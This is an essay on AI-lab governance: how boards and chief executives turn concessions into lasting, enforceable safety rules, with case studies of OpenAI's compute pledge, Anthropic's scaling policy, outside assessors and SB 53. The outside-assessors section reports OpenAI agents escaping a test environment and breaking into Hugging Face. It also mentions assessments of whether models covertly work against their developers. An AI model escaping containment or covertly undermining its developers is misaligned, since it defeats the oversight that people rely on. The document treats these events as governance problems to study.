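A chief executive will often notice that the directors respond more slowly to repeated threats. For example, the chair might telephone on the evening of her first threat and two directors might ask to see her, while a later threat goes on the agenda for next month. The directors may also stop asking what would persuade her to stay and discuss only the reform's cost. Both changes suggest that q has fallen. If the directors mention an earlier threat after which she stayed, she knows why, and repeating the threat more forcefully is unlikely to help.

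Falling L shows up in what the board does between disputes. It may invite the chief executive's deputy to present the budget, ask for a list of contacts at the main suppliers of computing power, or check the notice period in her contract. Directors may begin to meet her senior staff without her, much as Wilhelm II wanted to deal directly with Bismarck's ministers. None of this proves that they want her to go. Good boards plan for succession and talk to staff anyway, and a chief executive who cares about the mission ought to help them. Timing is stronger evidence, because if the board hires a search firm two weeks after a threat, the two are probably connected.

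The concessions may shrink. If her first threat to leave produced a rule with a date and a named person to enforce it, and her third produced a working group, the directors are conceding less to keep her. They may still believe she would leave but have decided they could manage without her.

Her allies may realise before she does that her threats have lost force. If the head of research would have signed a joint letter a year ago but now wants to think about it, the board would lose less from her departure than it once feared. Staff who joke about her next resignation have probably formed their own estimate of q.

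The board should watch for the same signs in its own threats. If directors have twice warned a chief executive that they will dismiss her if she skips another safety review, and have twice accepted her apology, a third warning is unlikely to have much effect. OpenAI's board has a particular difficulty because its predecessor dismissed the chief executive and reversed the decision within five days. The board would have to convince staff who remember winning that dispute that any future warning was serious.

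## Turning a concession into a lasting rule

### Why promises decay

When a chief executive's threat to resign succeeds, she usually gets a promise of reform. The board benefits at once because she stays, but it has to carry out the reform over months or years. By the time most of that work is due, she may have turned down the other job, and the board may have found that it can manage without her, either of which would make a new threat to resign less effective. A board that wins a promise of better testing by threatening to dismiss its chief executive has the same problem, since she has less to fear once the directors have renewed her contract.

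The board granted the reform, which costs it 20, when it saw a 0.3 chance (q) of losing 100 by refusing. Suppose that six months later almost all of that cost is still to come, and the directors see only a 0.1 chance that she would leave over a broken promise. Breaking the promise would then save almost 20 at an expected loss of 10, even if the directors were sincere when they made it.

She may also fail to notice a breach. If q is still 0.3 but she would detect a breach only half the time, the board's expected loss from breaking the promise is 15, again less than 20. A right to information that raised her chance of detection to 90% would increase the loss to 27, and the board would keep its word. But if q has fallen to 0.1, the expected loss is only 9 even with that right. The agreement would then need its own penalty, one the board valued at a little over 12.

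### What a lasting settlement contains

The agreement should begin with a measurable duty. OpenAI's 2025 settlement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware contains 20 concessions, by the count of Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the restructuring. One obliges the company to give the nonprofit the resources and personnel it reasonably requires. In September 2026 the campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Christiano's appointment, by contrast, came just in time to meet the deadline for directors without a seat on the company's board. Anyone can check that requirement by counting directors, without having to argue about what is reasonable. Appointing one director is also much cheaper than hiring a staff, so the wording may not explain the whole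 difference.

The duty needs a named owner who controls what has to be delivered. For computing power, that is whoever allocates the chips, not the head of safety research who is waiting for them. If the duty belongs to "the company", each manager can assume that another is handling it. The text should also name who takes over if the owner's job is eliminated.

A deadline matters most when it triggers an action. OpenAI undertook to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year. Seventeen months after the last revision, Not For Private Gain found that the framework still did not mention OpenAI's split into two entities. OpenAI may have reviewed the framework and changed nothing. But it had also intended to revise it before any model reached the "critical" level of capability, and it rated GPT-6 Astra critical for cyberattacks without having done so. In August 2026, OpenAI sensibly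 promised a revision and slowed its training in the meantime, but the missed deadlines themselves had not triggered any action.

Whoever relies on the promise needs a right to information that does not depend on the goodwill of the person she is checking. A monthly conversation with the chief executive is not enough, so the agreement should specify which records she receives, how soon, and whether she may show them to anyone else.

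The consequence of a breach should follow automatically. If the directors have to vote on whether to respond, they reopen the original dispute with less pressure on them than before. The consequence also has to be mild enough that they would let it happen. A board that has promised to halt all training over a late report will almost certainly waive the rule the first time a report is late, and everyone will then expect it to do so again.

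Finally, a body outside management should be able to enforce the rule, and changing it should require that body's consent. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has at least used its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its questions had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. The public does not know which models these were or what worried the committee, so it is hard to tell whether the company would have accepted a more expensive delay as readily.

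### Rewriting "more resources for safety research"

Suppose a chief executive has won a promise of "more resources for safety research". One extra laptop would satisfy it. The board could instead adopt a resolution along these lines:

1. In every quarter, the safety research group shall receive at least 10% of the accelerator-hours the company uses for all purposes, on its own chips or rented ones.
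2. The head of computing shall deliver this share. If the group closes or merges, the board's safety committee shall choose who receives the hours.
3. The duty starts on 1 April and continues until the board repeals it.
4. Within 20 days of each quarter's end, the head of computing shall send the committee and the head of safety research the total hours used, the hours delivered and every request refused. The committee may have an outside firm check the usage logs.
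5. The company shall add any shortfall to the next quarter's share. If the shortfall exceeds a fifth of what it owed, nobody may start a training run larger than the company's largest so far until the group has received the missing hours.
6. Any change needs the committee's consent and 60 days' notice to the head of safety research.

An accelerator-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip. If the company uses 50 million in a quarter, it owes the group 5 million. If it delivers only 3.5 million, the shortfall of 1.5 million is 30% of what it owed, so the limit on new training runs applies. If the company uses 60 million hours in the next quarter, it owes 6 million plus the missing 1.5 million. The head of computing has a reason to deliver the missing 1.5 million first, because doing so lets her lift the limit early in the quarter.

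People will look for ways around any such rule. A manager could hand over the oldest chips, so the board may want to weight the hours by each chip's speed. She could also relabel product work as safety research, which is harder to prevent. The best answer is probably to let the committee decide what counts. A fixed share may also be wasteful if the group doesn't have enough ideas to use all its chips. The group should be able to return unused hours in writing, so that there is an explanation for a low figure in the report.

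The sixth clause is weaker than it looks because, under Delaware law, a majority of directors can usually repeal a board resolution, even one that requires someone else's consent for repeal. The board would do better to put the clause in the certificate of incorporation, which the directors cannot amend alone, or in a contract with an outsider who could sue to enforce it. A bylaw is a middle option, but it helps only if the directors can't amend it alone.

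### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years, to a new superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team's job was to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI made the pledge voluntarily rather than to settle a dispute, but the pledge had the same weaknesses as a hurried concession.

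How much computing power the 20% represents depends on the total it is taken from. If a company has 100 units of computing power when it makes such a promise, the team gets 20. If the company then grows to 1,000 units, the same 20 are only 2% of the total. The promise also had no public milestones for its four-year period. Leike left less than a year into that period, so OpenAI could have replied that most of the computing power was still to come, and no outsider could have proved otherwise.

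Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever announced his departure. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power (Axios, 2024, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*). Later that month, Fortune cited unnamed people who said the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

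OpenAI disbanded the team and said it was spreading the work across the company. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that OpenAI needed to keep raising its safety work to match each new model, even if this delayed releases. OpenAI had a reasonable case for moving the work, since safety researchers who sit apart from the people building models may have little influence on them. But the pledge had been made to a specific team, and disbanding it left no team to object if the pledge wasn't kept.

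In August 2024 Altman reaffirmed a promise to devote at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources to safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. This version is more generous if the total grows with the company, but it is also easier to meet, because "safety" can cover much more than superalignment, including the filters on a commercial chatbot. A quarterly report under the resolution above would have shown by the end of 2023 whether the superalignment team was getting its share, while both of its leaders were still at the company.

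### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was far more detailed. Anthropic wrote that the policy implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. It dropped this pledge in the third version of the policy, which replaced the previous one in February 2026.

Anthropic argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" while careful ones lost the ability to do safety research, in passages quoted by PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also held that no single company could contain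 the risks at the highest levels, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*.

As NDTV's headline suggests, the change came in the week of a Pentagon deadline in the dispute over military use. That dispute concerned different rules, and Anthropic kept its position, so the timing alone doesn't show that the Pentagon caused the revision.

Critics objected that the company had given up the only part of the policy that could stop it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the company now relies on making arguments that it finds reasonable itself and then deciding that the benefits exceed the risks. He still thought it more honest to withdraw a commitment openly than to break it silently. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, takes a similar view about honesty. It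 welcomes the new reports but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account, and warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their promises.

In a personal defence, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, pointed out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought the promise was binding. He is right about the text, which is the best reason to read a policy's amendment clause before its commitments. Under the second version, Anthropic's board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before approving changes, but did not need the agreement of anyone outside the board.

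A promise to pause regardless of what competitors do may put a company at too great a disadvantage to last. If so, the company would have done better to write the exception into the rule, so that it had to prove its reason for continuing was true. The rule could, for instance, have allowed it to continue only after an outside reviewer confirmed that a rival had released an equally dangerous model.

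The new version has strengths of its own. It requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals, regular risk reports and some outside review. One goal, set in February, was to develop an internal method by 1 January 2027 that was at least as good as Anthropic's public bounty programme at finding ways past the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on 6 October 2026 and keeps the original wording, so readers can check whether the company weakened it. However, Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and it has kept revising the policy, which had reached version 3.4 by July.

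On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep pace with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The old pledge had covered training, which this pause apparently does not. Still, the pause is evidence against the critics' fear that a company without a binding promise would never stop. There is less assurance that the pause will last, because Anthropic can end it at any time.

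### Outside assessors as a source of information

The two sides in a dispute can disagree for months about what a company's models are doing, so access to the facts is often more useful than another promise about conduct. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The research nonprofit METR helped to investigate. On 12 September Altman pledged that independent evaluators would have access like an employee's, which matched a pledge by Anthropic.

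On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. The terms below come from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors, as reported by thezvi and in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI may withhold some information and chooses which staff they meet |
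| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing what happens inside the models | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

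Apollo's publication terms are the most carefully drafted. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that, so readers would at least know where the gaps were.

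These agreements probably do not meet Altman's pledge as most people would understand it. An employee can read the company's internal messages and talk to any colleague, but the assessors can do neither. In October METR had proposed access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalled hearing auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why the auditors had to, given what Altman had promised.

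In OpenAI's defence, it called this a first phase, and it has to protect trade secrets, security and the assessments themselves. The assessors also get more access than their predecessors did. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) records OpenAI's statement that it had given outside laboratories early and near-final versions of its o3 model. The 2026 agreements add access to training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers. Nathan Calvin has criticised METR's assignment as extremely narrow but considers the collaborations a reasonable first step. Mother Jones is harsher, though its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

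thezvi observes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the larger gap for anyone trying to enforce a settlement. A board could add that check to the next round and require the assessors to send their reports to its safety committee before OpenAI removes anything from them.

### The dismissed researchers' letter

Assessors also depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Balesni and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. On 8 October the three published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies.

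They wrote that they had acted within their jobs and the company's norms, while OpenAI was still writing the rules for such an investigation. They denied leaking a story about less monitorable models to the press. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email and reported it within minutes. By their account, she had already asked the IT staff to remove the access that let her open it. The three asked OpenAI to honour its promise to embed auditors, preserve its ability to monitor what its models are doing, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They feared that the company would use their dismissal as a pretext for ending or narrowing its work with METR.

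OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, according to the statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company denied dismissing the researchers for raising concerns, said it was finalising contracts with assessors, and agreed that developers needed to preserve monitorability. Korbak said he was told only orally that he had been dismissed for how he communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

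Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers can describe only the accusations they know about. The contracts followed in November, so the company did not abandon outside assessment, though METR got less than it wanted. The three had written to the oversight bodies, but OpenAI's research leaders sent the reply.

A written rule about what staff may tell assessors would have helped whichever side is telling the truth, by giving OpenAI a clause to cite if the researchers broke it, or the researchers a defence if they followed it. A settlement that promises outside access should include such a rule from the first day, and someone other than the employee's manager should settle doubtful cases.

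### Help from outside the organisation

Some safeguards apply whatever the two sides have agreed. American securities law requires a listed company to report within four business days when a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, if an executive officer knows of the disagreement. Under Item 5.02 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events, the company must describe the disagreement and file any letter the director wrote about it. The director can also respond to the company's description, and the company must file that response.

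A safety-minded director can use this rule without leaking anything. Before she leaves, she should tell an executive in writing what she objects to and give the same reasons in her resignation letter. If she cites personal reasons to be polite, the company need not report a disagreement. A chief executive gets this protection only if she is also a director and resigns her board seat over the dispute. When someone leaves only an executive post, the company has to report the departure but not the reason. The rule now covers Anthropic, but it will not cover OpenAI unless the company lists its shares or otherwise becomes subject to the same reporting requirements.

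State law can make a company's own policy enforceable. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows the attorney general to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, including failure to follow the framework. Companies may respond by promising less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. In the older document OpenAI commits to working with third parties on evaluations, while in the newer one it "may solicit and obtain input". The Preparedness Framework remains in force, but SB 53's penalties apply to the newer, weaker document.

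SB 53 requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved but does not require them to hire any. A law that made audits compulsory would strengthen assessors' position, because a company could no longer end their access by letting a contract lapse. The law would still need to specify who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and who reads the full report, all of which OpenAI and its assessors had to negotiate.

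California's attorney general also sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November over the Hugging Face incident, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). He asked for court-ordered changes and penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has ruled. The two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, so the case may show little about how well he could enforce the 2025 conditions. The penalties would be minor for a company of OpenAI's size, but a court order could bind it for years.

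In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. NDTV Profit reported that its terms included internal controls and outside auditors. OpenAI cited the Accord when announcing the four assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so it seems to have had some effect. But thezvi suspected a retreat because OpenAI didn't also mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September. When two promises overlap, a company can keep the easier one and claim credit for both, so a settlement should state which earlier promises remain in force.

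### A checklist for judging a settlement

A director or chief executive can put these questions to a draft before signing it.

1. Could someone who missed the negotiations work out from the text and the records whether the organisation complied last quarter?
2. Does the person who owes the duty control what she has to deliver, and who inherits it if her job or the receiving team disappears?
3. Is anything due within the next 90 days, while both sides still remember why they agreed?
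4. If management wanted to hide a breach, who would find out, and from which document?
5. May staff speak to the people checking compliance, and is that permission in writing?
6. What happens after a breach if nobody calls a meeting, and would the board really let it happen?
7. Whose consent does a change or waiver need, and does that person depend on the chief executive for her job?
8. Does the text provide for the likeliest excuse for abandoning it, such as a competitor's launch, and say who judges whether the excuse is true?
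9. Would the rule survive a reorganisation or a share sale?
10. If the person who won the concession left tomorrow, who would still have both the right and a reason to enforce it?
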